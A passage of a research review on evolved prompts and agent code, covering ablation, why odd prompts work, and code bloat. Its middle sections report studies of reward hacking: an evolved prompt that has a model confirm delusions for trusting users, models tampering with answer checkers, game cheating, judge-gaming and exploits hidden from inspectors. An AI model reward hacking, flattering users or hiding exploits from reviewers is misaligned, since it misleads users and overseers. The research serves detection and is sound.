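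The differences were smaller in the larger of the two models, so it was unclear whether they would disappear in better ones. More recent work suggests that some remain. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) report in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that a small subset of a model's activations is enough to tell machine-made prompts from natural ones. They also found that machine-made prompts follow a similar path through several families of instruction-trained models. These prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rarer in the training data.

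A model can process two prompts differently and still find the same meaning in them. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes three models trained on a small dataset whose instructions had been replaced with garbled equivalents found by search. Against the same models trained on the readable instructions, their win rates were 49.78% for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would be a tie. The paper concludes that models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer a meaning from the rest. The training result supports this only indirectly, because only the instructions were garbled and the models may have learned most of what they needed from the answers.

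### Readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task

Fluent prompts can also have effects that their wording doesn't explain. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task properly. Others described a different task or put an irrelevant remark, such as advice on boiling bonito flakes, between the two sentences. They tested models with up to 175 billion parameters. Given a few examples, the models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones.

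T0++, a model trained on many written instructions, was tested without examples. It scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged their grammar correctly would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the template was a remark that inflections are annoying and that, thankfully, Middle English had dropped most of them.

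One explanation is that the models ignored the template and recognised the task from the pair of sentences. Webson and Pavlick reject the simplest version of this explanation, because templates with no added text did much worse and at least one kind of misleading template hurt most models. The choice of answer words mattered more than the instructions. In one test, making a model reply "no" when the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" when it did not lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points.

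When given no examples, T0++ was also the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of template. It had the broadest instruction training of the models in the study, so the meaning of a prompt may well have more effect on later models. But a prompt with correct instructions can still score well for some other reason, and an evolutionary search cannot distinguish it from a prompt that works because of its meaning if their scores are equal.

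*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) describes a prompt that shows how easily people can over-explain a high score. Battle and Gollapudi had Llama2-70B improve its own prompt for grade-school mathematics. One result began "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence" and made the model open its answer with a captain's log. They remark that an affinity for *Star Trek* appears to improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

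The reported figures give little evidence that the prompt helped. With it, the model solved 66% of the 50 questions that the search had used to choose the prompt, but only 52% of 50 other questions. With no system message, the model solved 60% of those other questions. The 8-point gap is only four questions, so it could be chance. An inspector should check that an odd sentence works on new cases before trying to explain why it works.

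*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) describes searches that improved prompts for questions requiring several facts. The prompts included a rule to return only a JSON object (a standard data format). GEPA, which rewrites prompts using a record of what went wrong, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19.3% to 62.2%. Its prompts still contained the JSON rule, but 38.9% of the outputs began with reasoning.

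The starting prompt did not produce clean JSON either, but its usual fault was a code fence around the object, which software can easily strip. The reasoning was a bigger problem. When the researchers limited outputs to 200 tokens, software could not extract an answer from 27.5% of them, compared with 0.7% under the starting prompt. A reader who assumed the outputs followed the rule would have missed this.

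### Why the best prompt can look unlike the task

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, using models simple enough to analyse exactly. Suppose a model has learned only from sequences of coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone wants the model to produce 70% heads and can show it ten flips as a prompt.

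Ten heads in a row are a better prompt than the natural choice of seven heads and three tails, although they look less like the desired output. The prompt works as evidence about which coin is in use. Ten heads are (0.7/0.2)¹⁰, or about 276,000, times more likely to come from the 70% coin than from the 20% coin, while a sequence of seven heads and three tails is only (0.7/0.2)⁷ × (0.3/0.8)³, or about 339, times more likely. Nobody could see why ten heads are the best prompt without knowing that the alternative was a 20% coin.

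Language models learn from a mixture of texts far more varied than coin flips, and the people who read their prompts rarely know what was in it. An odd phrase could work by pointing strongly to one kind of text in that mixture. Wenliang and colleagues do not claim that their coin experiments fully explain large models.

They also tested real language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many prompts meant to introduce positive or negative film reviews, and the researchers measured how well each prompt helped GPT-2 and Gemma-3 predict real reviews. The best prompt did not always express the same sentiment as the reviews. With 250 reviews, the search very rarely identified the best prompt, and it needed about 1,700 to do so half the time. Promptbreeder scored each prompt on 100 questions. A winning prompt may therefore have beaten close rivals by luck, in which case its wording would not explain why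 it won.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Counting what successful prompts contain is an easy way to look for the reason behind their scores. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) does this for eight models. The model Flash Lite gained the most, with prompts that were about 78% examples and 22% chess advice. Only an ablation could show whether the examples or the advice produced the gain.

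The refund prompt from the start of this report is short enough to show how this works. Its fitness was the share of cases closed on the same day. All the scores below are invented, and each version handles 200 new cases:

| Version of the prompt | Closed the same day | Refused for lack of a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92% | 31% |
| Without "Read the customer's message twice" | 92% | 31% |
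| Without "Reply warmly and in full sentences" | 90% | 31% |
| Without "Where details are missing, settle the matter in the simplest way" | 65% | 4% |
| Without "Leave nothing open overnight" | 88% | 27% |
| Without both "Read…" and "Reply…" | 80% | 30% |

Deleting the sentence about missing details lowers the score by 27 points, far more than chance would explain, and refusals also fall by 27 points. This strongly suggests that the prompt scores well because the model closes cases by refusing them. The second column is essential because the scores alone would show which sentence matters but not what it makes the model do.

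The smaller drops of 2 and 4 points could be noise, because with 200 cases for each version, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points. An inspector would need more cases to tell whether "Leave nothing open overnight" adds anything.

The table also shows why a sentence that seems useless may still have an effect. Deleting "Read…" alone changes nothing, and deleting "Reply…" alone changes almost nothing, but deleting both lowers the score by 12 points. Perhaps either sentence is enough to make the model consider a case before it decides. Testing every combination of four sentences takes 16 versions of the prompt, but 20 sentences would take more than a million.

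Even for the sentence about missing details, the table doesn't show whether it would work alone, whether a different sentence would have the same effect, or why the model treats refusal as the simplest way. Deleting the sentence also shortens the prompt and moves the other sentences, so replacing it with a neutral one of similar length would help separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its presence, much as Rakotonirina and colleagues separated key tokens from fillers. All the results hold only for one model and one mix of customers.

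*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) reports an ablation of this kind on five datasets. The researchers deleted the role and the response format from their final prompts, and in other versions restored the original wording of the task or the context. Every change lowered the score on average. Restoring the original task wording lowered it most, by about 10 points, so the search had improved that part most. That average includes a 28-point loss on grade-school mathematics, and the loss on the other four datasets works out to only about 6 points on average.

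## Whether an evolved prompt states the exploit it relies on

An inspector who only wants to find harmful instructions can do so without knowing what every sentence adds to the score, as long as the prompt states the harmful strategy in plain words. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, argue that evolved prompts usually do this when a language model writes them. They studied reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. They presented the study in February 2026 and released an updated paper in June.

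### Why a learned exploit should appear in the prompt

They compare prompt evolution with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. Nobody can simply read an exploit learned this way, so developers often look for exploits in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll point out that some models answer without written reasoning, and that a model that does reason can still make a quick decision without mentioning it. They add that the reasoning covers only the tasks that have come up so far, so a strategy for rare inputs may stay hidden, and that finding a hack in the chain of thought gives developers no direct way to remove it.

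A prompt search leaves the weights alone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes this with a formula that can be written as follows, where *x* is the task, *y* the answer, p₀ the starting prompt and p the evolved one:

before the search: P(y | p₀, x)
after the search: P(y | p, x)

The same model produces both sets of probabilities. If the tools and tasks also stay the same, any change in the agent's behaviour comes from the difference between p₀ and p, so whatever the search has found is somewhere in the text.

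A person who reads an evolved prompt may still be unable to find the exploit it relies on. For the exploit to be visible, the model that writes the prompts has to describe it in ordinary words, and that description has to be what causes the behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll expect both conditions to hold for GEPA, the search they used, in which a language model rewrites the prompt. A clear description helps such a search because another model has to follow it. They call methods that store what they learn in readable text "legible learning".

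### Three tasks with a built-in exploit

The researchers built three tasks whose reward a model could exploit:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the model earns its reward by following the hint. On the other questions it has to answer correctly.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show whether a user accepts AI advice uncritically. The model earns reward by agreeing with the trusting users, which gives it an incentive to sort people by how easily they believe it.
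- **Word Chain** asks for a chain such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, in which each pair of neighbours comes from a phrase ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"). The model also has to criticise its own chain. A second model grades the work after reading this criticism and may reject a link because of it, so the best strategy is to insist that every link is fine.

In all three tasks, a model can exploit the reward without first reasoning about how to do it. The researchers chose the tasks for this reason, and the choice favours the prompts, because the chain of thought is least likely to reveal this kind of exploit. They acknowledge that reward hacking in programming tasks usually takes planning, so it usually shows in the reasoning.

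### Prompts compared with chains of thought

Biddulph and Carroll compared evolved prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that hacked about equally often. They checked whether the prompts described the hacking strategy and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought. On all three tasks, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy in "a significant majority of cases", while the trained models mentioned it less consistently. On the sycophancy task, the trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe the user's delusion, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

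The check on prompts is easier to pass than the check on trained models, because a prompt has to describe the strategy only once, while a model has to mention it in every new answer. This helps an inspector, who can read one text that covers every case the agent will meet. But only a "significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it. The post that introduces the study gives no percentage for the rest, which are the prompts most likely to get past a reader.

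How reliably a chain of thought discloses an exploit also depends on the model and its training. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes tests in which models received hints that appealed to their tendency to please the user. The models followed these hints 45.5% of the time and acknowledged them 43.6% of the time, so the reasoning often left out a real influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows that training can improve disclosure. Models trained to repair faulty code, and rewarded only for passing tests they could see, learned to store the expected answers in a lookup table. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Some training methods made the models state this shortcut in their reasoning, though they kept using it. The advantage that Biddulph and Carroll found for prompts over chains of thought could therefore shrink if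 developers adopt such methods.

### What a reader can learn from the sycophancy prompt

The published evolved prompt for the sycophancy task begins with an instruction to maximise reward by imitating an "Expert" whose opinions depend on the user's history. The model should first check its notes on the user. A user who consults doctors or lawyers, or checks facts, counts as a "Skeptic", and the model should treat their suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or an error of reasoning. A user who acts on AI advice "without review" counts as a "Believer", and the model should confirm their suspicion as fact and support it with talk of quantum effects, security reports or hidden technology.

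Two sample answers follow. In one, a sceptical user reads that there is no scientific evidence that their tiles are tracking them. In the other, a trusting user reads that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and is advised to use signal-blocking pouches. Most of the remaining text is about style, such as heavy bolding, no section headings and an empathetic greeting.

A reader can predict from the prompt which users the model will be truthful with. The trained models' reasoning almost never revealed this. The harm is also easy to recognise, because the prompt tells the model to confirm delusions for the people least likely to check them.

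The evolved prompts for this task often tell the model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward for those users included a criterion for suggesting that they talk to a human. Someone who had never seen the reward could have guessed at this criterion from the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompts in this way to find and repair faulty rewards. In Hinted MMLU, for instance, developers could learn from an evolved prompt that their training data contains accidental hints, and remove them.

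As with other evolved prompts, readers cannot tell from the wording which instructions matter, and the rules about bold text and greetings take up much of the prompt.

### Shortening and sanitising

The researchers dealt with this clutter by shortening, an automatic procedure that removes the parts of a prompt that do not contribute to its reward. They also tested sanitising, in which a language model deletes the parts that describe reward hacking and leaves the rest. They show both on the sycophancy prompt:

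| Content | Evolved prompt | After shortening | After shortening and sanitising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of maximising reward | Present | Gone | Gone |
| How to tell trusting users from sceptical ones | Present | Present | Gone |
| Reply based on science | For sceptical users | For sceptical users | For everyone |
| Reply that confirms the conspiracy | For trusting users | For trusting users | Gone |
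| Practical advice | Therapy or encryption, depending on the user | The same | Professional-sounding, such as therapy |
| Rules on bold text, greetings and tone | Present | Gone | Gone |

The shortened prompt makes the exploit much easier to see. But shortening keeps the text that raises the reward, and that text doesn't always explain the behaviour. Here it removed the opening words about maximising reward, which would have alerted many readers. If the sample answers alone were enough to produce a hack, the procedure could also delete the sentence that describes the hack. An inspector should therefore read both the full and shortened prompts.

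Sanitising generally lowered both the rate of hacking and the reward that the search had been maximising, but raised the true reward, the researchers' measure of what they wanted. So the evolved prompts contained useful advice alongside the exploits, and deleting the exploits left much of it in place.

The last column of the table is an illustration, because Biddulph and Carroll did not combine the two procedures in their experiments. It also shows a risk of judging a cleaned prompt on the original task. The short, sanitised version supplies the words "There is no scientific evidence" for every user. That works when the simulated users' ideas are all false or speculative, but it would be the wrong reply to someone with a well-founded suspicion.

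*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar effect of deleting text. The researchers trained two Qwen models on arithmetic problems that the models could also pass by tampering with the program that checked the answers. During training, each prompt ended with the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." The models cheated almost every time when the prompt included this sentence, and almost never after the researchers removed it.

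The result supports sanitising, but it also shows that reading a prompt may not reveal the exploit. That sentence doesn't mention changing the checking program. The models had learned how to cheat through training, so the method was in their weights and the sentence only triggered it. A prompt evolved on top of a specially trained model could work the same way, and a reader would then find a harmless remark instead of a description of the exploit.

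### Exploits that the prompt does not describe

Training is not the only way for a harmless-looking phrase to cause hacking. In a few cases, Biddulph and Carroll found that the sanitising model had deleted the main description of a hack but left "remnants" that still induced it. Hacking fell in these cases without stopping. Sample answers that demonstrate a hack can act as remnants, and the researchers give two less obvious examples:

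- In Hinted MMLU, some hints take the form of a fake Python script that appears to grade the answer. A system prompt that calls the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" makes it copy the script's answer more often.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, telling the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tends to make it confirm the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. In the full prompt, this instruction is part of a rule about sounding serious, empathetic and professional.

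Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably notice the parts of a prompt that look weird and consider whether they might be hacks. The jargon is odd enough to be noticed this way, but the remark about a grading script looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the questions contain such scripts. The reader therefore needs to know the tasks as well as the prompt.

Wahi describes a production system in which a language model graded explanations of defects. One change to the prompt, adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the share of explanations approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A rule about which terms to use would look like ordinary house style to a reader who did not know the judge's preferences.

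Wahi mentions another incident, in which incorrect labels in the data led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt. Even a careful reading of the final prompt would not reveal that the rules had been removed. An inspector would have to compare the prompt with its ancestors.

### Hacks that were there before the search

A hack that the model already performs has little reason to appear in an evolved prompt. In an earlier version of Biddulph and Carroll's Word Chain task, the model was told to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no self-criticism, even before the search began. An instruction to leave out the criticism would therefore have gained little. Biddulph and Carroll solved the problem by having the model list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They suggest that finding out whether a task rewards hacking may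 require starting with a model that does not already hack.

Wahi's notation makes the point precisely. Let the gap be an agent's measured reward minus its true reward, with both on the same scale. The part that the search is responsible for is

gap after the search − gap before the search

Suppose an agent's measured score rises from 60 to 90 while its true score rises from 50 to 55, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 35. The changes to the prompt have to account for the additional 25 points, but the prompt doesn't have to mention whatever caused the first 10.

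Cheating without being told to is common enough to matter. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle in which they could cheat by finding a hidden solution or using a bug. They sometimes cheated when the prompt contained only the rules of the game. Telling them to follow the rules reduced the cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further but did not eliminate it. An agent could therefore cheat even if its evolved prompt clearly bans cheating, and only test runs would show this.

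### What prompts miss compared with reinforcement learning

In two of the three tasks, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had reported that their method, GEPA, can outperform reinforcement learning, so the ranking probably depends on the task. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. They partly closed the gap by giving GEPA sample answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This helped even when they hid that model's reasoning.

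The shortfall matters when someone uses an evolved prompt to learn what reinforcement learning would teach a model, because the prompt may omit the strategies that earned the extra reward. A commenter on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* proposed studying these missing strategies by comparing the trained model's internal activations with those of the prompted model. The commenter also suggested repeating the search from different random starts to see whether the prompts converge. Finding the same exploit repeatedly would be stronger evidence that the task rewards it than finding it in a single prompt.

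A search's failure to find a strategy matters much less to someone inspecting the evolved agent itself. As long as the weights stay fixed, the agent has not learned any strategy that the search did not find.

### Finding the exploit in practice

Biddulph and Carroll expect that a person could inspect the prompts carefully, because each search produces just one, but they report no test with human readers. A language model did all the sanitising. The researchers had also designed the exploits, so they knew what a prompt that relied on one would look like, which someone inspecting prompts in practice might not.

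Work by other groups gives some idea of how well the expectation holds, though none of it repeats the original experiments. The most encouraging case is in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), where one evolved prompt strongly told the model never to answer "unknown", the rarest correct answer. Obeying this instruction improved the model's results on the more common yes-or-no questions at the expense of the rest. Nobody had planted this exploit, and the evolved prompt still stated it in plain English. However, the prompt was more than 49 lines long, and the researchers identified its most important part by ablation, testing each section alone and then the whole prompt without that section.

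A prompt's length can make it much harder to read. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* reports, in its review of earlier work, that some methods have produced prompts up to 14.7 times as long as the originals. A person can read one such prompt closely, but if every generation in a lineage goes into use, they would have to repeat that effort for each one.

Even a reader who sees the relevant sentence may not be able to tell whether it is an exploit. In *PrefPO* (2026), a language model judged whether prompts were gaming the criteria used to score them. It flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, a method that revises prompts using written feedback, 37% of those from PrefPO, the paper's own method, and 12.8% of the original prompts, which had not been optimized. One original prompt asked for business ideas for developing regions and required the answer to be in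 English. The judge flagged the language requirement as a possible hack because the scoring criteria did not mention language. *PrefPO* describes such cases as unavoidable because no clear line separates a helpful clarification from a needless restriction.

It may also be unclear why a prompt changed from one version to the next, even when each version is in good English. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, criticise GEPA for changing prompts along a path that people cannot interpret. When they gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

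### From prompts to scaffolds

Biddulph and Carroll did not test searches over whole scaffolds, but they expect similar benefits because a scaffold also stores its changes in a form that people can read. Any exploit the search has learned must be somewhere in the prompts, the code or the other stored text. It is less likely to be described plainly in code than in a prompt, because an instruction to a language model usually has to express what the model should do, while a program can carry out a series of steps even if nothing in it describes their purpose.

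Wahi warns against treating every small edit as a change of wording. If an edit gives an agent access to files and mainly exposes an answer key, its length is a poor guide to its importance. The line of code may look like routine configuration, and a reader would have to know what the files contain to see the problem. The same is true of changes that interfere with the scoring.

Inspecting prompts could also change what the search produces. Biddulph and Carroll do not expect GEPA to write illegible prompts unless someone trains the language model behind it to do so. But in their experiments, prompts were not penalised for describing the exploit openly. If developers discarded every variant in which a reviewer found an exploit and continued the search from the rest, the remaining variants could include some that induce the same behaviour through sample answers or jargon. Repeating this selection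 could unintentionally make exploits harder to read.

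## How evolved agent code grows and what makes it hard to follow

Programs often get longer as they evolve. Researchers saw this in genetic programming decades before language models could write code, and found that much of the added code did nothing. Agent code also grows when a language model edits it, for partly different reasons. The model gives the new code sensible names and comments, which make it easier to read but sometimes describe it incorrectly.

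### Bloat in genetic programming

Genetic programming is the older practice of evolving programs by random changes. It usually stores a program as a tree whose branches are expressions. In a step called crossover, the system typically makes an offspring by replacing a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another.

After some generations, evolved programs often grow quickly while their scores barely improve. Researchers call this bloat. Much of the added code is inert, meaning it has no effect on the program's output. For example, a search could replace (y − y) in the expression x + (y − y) with a much longer expression that always equals zero, without changing the score.

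If fitness ignores length, selection has no reason to remove inert code. That explains why it can stay but not why it builds up. There are several theories about the build-up:

- Inert code can hitchhike. When it happens to sit beside useful code, it spreads along with it.
- It can protect a program from crossover. If all 20 nodes of a tree matter, every random cut hits something important. With 60 inert nodes added, only a quarter of the cuts do, so more of the offspring keep their parent's score.
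- Harmless changes may add more than they remove. A cut that takes out only inert code can't remove more than the inert branch, but the branch that replaces it can be any size.
- For every short program that works, there are many longer ones that do the same thing. A search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore tend to end up with long ones.

These explanations are compatible, and several may apply in the same run.

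### Which causes remain when a language model makes the edits

A language model doesn't cut programs at random points, so inert code does little to protect useful code. Hitchhiking still happens, because one edit often contains several changes and the search scores them together. If one change helps, the search can keep the others too, even if they do nothing useful.

The imbalance between adding and removing code also remains, in a different form. A model can often add a feature without analyzing all the existing code, but to delete something safely, it must first check that nothing else depends on it.

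The model's instructions can also encourage code to grow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues told o1, which proposes each change, to consider what feature or tool "could be added or improved". They told it to prefer changing an existing tool to creating a new one, but didn't ask it to simplify the code.

Repairs can also make code grow. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT's repeated attempts to correct faulty code often made it more complex without fully fixing it.

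### Counting the paths through a program

Length is a crude guide to how hard code is to follow, because a long list of simple steps can be easier than a short tangle of conditions. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give the formula as

complexity = E − N + 2P

The formula treats the program as a graph. N is the number of nodes (blocks of code), E is the number of edges (possible steps from one block to another), and P is the number of separate graphs. For a single function, the result is one more than the number of decision points, such as `if`, `for` and `while`.

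Here is a small function that passes a task to a model:

```python
def solve(task):
    return model(task)
```

It has no decision points, so its complexity is 1. Suppose an edit adds a guard against empty tasks and up to three tries:

```python
def solve(task, max_tries=3):
    if not task:
        return None
    for attempt in range(max_tries):
        answer = model(task)
        if is_valid(answer):
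            return answer
    return None
```

This version has three decision points, so its complexity is 4. The graph has 9 edges and 7 nodes if the function's exit counts as a node, which also gives 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. The edit is easy to read, but to predict what the function will do, a reader now has to consider an empty task, a valid answer, an invalid answer followed by a retry, and three failures in a row.

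Cyclomatic complexity doesn't account for the language model's behavior. A function that only sends a thousand-word prompt has a complexity of 1, even though the model might respond in many different ways.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine's code grew

The appendix by Zhang and colleagues prints six edits that lead from the first agent to the best SWE-bench agent. The line numbers in the diffs show how much each file grew:

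| | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main file (`coding_agent.py`) | 203 lines | 347 lines |
| File-editing tool (`tools/edit.py`) | 155 lines | 242 lines |
| Code that calls the model (`llm_withtools.py`) | | 77 lines longer |
| New files | | 3 test files with 196 lines, and 1 empty file |
| Complexity of the main function | 1 | 12 |

The main function, `forward()`, runs the agent on a task. In the first agent, it builds one instruction and passes it to the model. The first edit makes it retry if the model changes nothing or changes only test files, which raises its complexity to 6. A later edit collects several candidate solutions and picks one, raising the complexity to 7. The last edit shows the model its earlier solutions with their test results and breaks ties between the best ones, raising the complexity to 12. Tools that also count each `and` in a condition would give 14.

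The agent's own code, excluding tests, grew by 308 lines while its SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. With a gain that large, much of the new code is probably useful. The agent that evolved on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, grew more for a smaller gain. Its main file went from 188 lines to about 450, and its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The best puzzle-solving agent from ADAS is much smaller, a single function of about 65 lines. Its control flow is mainly loops over fixed numbers of solutions, critics and revisions. The ADAS meta agent writes a whole program each time, so old code survives only if the model copies it, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine old code stays unless an edit removes it. Both agents are small compared with the 1,364-line tool that another system, Agentic Harness Engineering, evolved.

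More code doesn't always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues compare two edits meant to let the agent change part of a file without overwriting all of it. One edit kept the old command and added well over 100 lines to the editing tool, including a check on whether the first or last three lines of a file have changed too much. The check uses a 70% similarity threshold that is not explained in the code. That agent scored 23.3%. The other edit replaced the old command with a simple search-and-replace command, and that agent scored 40.5%. The two agents may have had different parents, so the edits may not account for the whole gap.

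### Inert code in the best agent

The code of the best SWE-bench agent contains several pieces that do nothing or almost nothing:

- The first edit lists the files that a patch changes by looking for lines that start with "+++ b/". It then checks each name in order to skip deleted files, which appear as "+++ /dev/null". Such a line never matches the first pattern, so the check can never have any effect.
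- The fourth edit adds an input called `system_message` to a function that calls the model. The function overwrites this input before using it.
- The fifth edit stops the main loop once the agent has three valid solutions. The loop also stops after three attempts, so with the default settings the new limit makes no difference.
- The same edit ends with a "final validation" that runs the tests again on the chosen solution. The agent writes the result to its log and does nothing else with it.

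A random mutation would rarely produce inert code this tidy. Each piece has a clear name or a plausible purpose, so a reader is likely to assume it matters. The third example could also become active if someone changed the default number of attempts, and deleting it as dead code would then change the agent's behaviour.

### Comments that describe the code wrongly

The fourth edit also adds a function that shortens a conversation when it gets too long for the model. According to its description, the function "keeps tool results as is for accuracy", but only the last two messages stay unchanged. Older tool results either go into a summary as text or disappear. According to another comment, the function returns the original messages along with the most recent ones if the summary fails, but the code returns only the first message and the most recent ones.

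A reader who trusted these comments would expect the agent to still have the exact test output from early in a long task. If the agent had lost that output, it might repeat work or make a false claim about an earlier test, and the reader would look for the cause in the wrong place.

The same edit contains a problem that no comment mentions. After shortening a conversation, the function that calls the model calls itself, with no limit on how often. If a conversation of only one or two messages is already too long, the shortening function returns it unchanged, and the same error recurs until Python stops the program. The instructions from Zhang and colleagues forbid `while True` loops because they could leave the agent stuck, but a function that calls itself can have the same effect and is harder to spot.

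Other mistakes are visible only to someone who knows the tasks. The first edit is meant to reject patches that change only tests, and it identifies a test file by the start or end of its path. Some of the SWE-bench tasks come from the astronomy project Astropy, which keeps its tests in folders such as `astropy/wcs/tests/`. The check doesn't recognise these, so it would treat a patch that changed only Astropy's tests as a change to source code and accept it.

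The best Polyglot agent has a command for inserting text at a given line. One of its edits moved the insertion point down by a line and added a comment about inserting "at the correct position". As a result, the command can no longer insert text above the first line of a non-empty file. The search kept this edit, perhaps because the agent had other ways to change a file.

None of these faults looks harmful, and Sakana AI reports that its reviews of the changes found only attempts to improve coding ability. A person can review six edits by hand, but even then, checking the comments means tracing what the code does with each value.

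### Model-written and human-written code

Evolved agent code would be harder to follow from the start if language models wrote unusually unreadable code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared Python functions written by people with functions that five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3, wrote for the same 2,735 tasks. The tasks came from open-source projects (1,000) and LeetCode, a website with programming exercises (1,735). All the human-written code dated from before 2022, when language models were not yet widely used.

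The researchers built an automatic readability model that scores features such as wording, structure and layout. Model-written code scored about the same overall as human-written code, but it had its own typical problems, including needlessly complex structures, redundant comments and calls to unfamiliar library functions. Asking for a particular style, specifying the function's inputs and outputs, or adding constraints was associated with more readable code, though the prompt had limited influence overall.

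The LeetCode comparison was demanding because it used the most upvoted human solutions, but a program, not people, scored the code. The models also wrote each function from scratch, in at most 100 lines, so the study provides little evidence about code that has gone through many rounds of editing.

Xu and colleagues found that model-written code can be more or less complex than human-written code, depending on the programming language. They had models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, solve 200 programming-contest problems 32 times each. In Python, every model's code had higher cyclomatic complexity than human-written code, while in C and C++ all but one of the models produced less complex code than people did. When models revised a working human solution instead of starting from scratch, their Python was generally more compact, which suggests that editing existing code need not make it longer.

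Automatic measures can also reward the wrong things. One index of maintainability that Xu and colleagues define includes a bonus for comments:

bonus = 50 × sin(√(2.4 × comment ratio))

If a fifth of the code is comments, the bonus is about 32 points, whether or not the comments are true. A search that used this index in its fitness function could therefore raise its score by adding false or useless comments.

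### Keeping evolved code short

Genetic programming has a standard remedy for bloat called parsimony pressure, which subtracts a penalty for length from the fitness:

new fitness = score − c × length

The constant c sets how much an edit must raise the score for each line of code it adds. Suppose an edit raises an agent's score by 0.4 points and adds 60 lines. With c = 0.01, the penalty for those lines is 0.6 points, so fitness falls by 0.2 and the search rejects the edit. It would accept the same edit if c were below about 0.0067.

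At c = 0.01, parsimony pressure would have made little difference to the final outcome in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The penalty for the 308 added lines would have been about 3 points, against a gain of 30. The penalty would also rarely have determined which of two similar agents ranked higher, because their scores were noisy. For an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6 points, ten times the penalty for 60 lines. A larger c would matter more, but it could also make the search reject useful features whose benefits appear only after later edits build on them.

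Short code is not always readable. If a length penalty counts lines, a search can lower it by deleting helpful comments, putting several steps on one line, or moving complicated instructions from the code into a prompt. Counting the elements of the program and the words in its prompts would close some of these loopholes, but would still favour terse code over clear code.

Another option is to remove inert code after the search. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Price of an Explanation* with programs they had evolved for quantum error correction. These programs, called decoders, work out from noisy measurements which errors have probably occurred in a quantum computer. After pruning, two of the best decoders had only four or five steps each and gave the same results as the full versions on 32,768 test samples. So inert code appeared even though the search could use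 only a small set of operations.

A language model can also tidy the code. Peitek and colleagues had GPT-5.1 improve the readability of 230 pieces of Java code five times in a row. The first rounds renamed things, split code into smaller functions and removed comments, and later rounds changed less and less. The code settled even when the researchers had first removed the comments or replaced the names with meaningless ones. In a few cases the model broke the code, which could happen in any round. Tidying an evolved agent would therefore require new tests, and the model might remove comments that people need.

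### What it costs to demand a program

A stricter way to require readable output from a search is to accept only programs as answers. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured how much this requirement lowers performance on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 of 120 puzzles when it could draw the answer directly. When it had to write a program that turned each input into the right output, the best method solved 68.

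This comparison somewhat favours direct answers, which used about 17 model calls per puzzle, while the programs could use at most 16. But the gap grew with a stronger model. Under a slightly more lenient scoring rule and with eight attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved about 110 puzzles directly, 73 with free Python and 67 with a restricted vocabulary.

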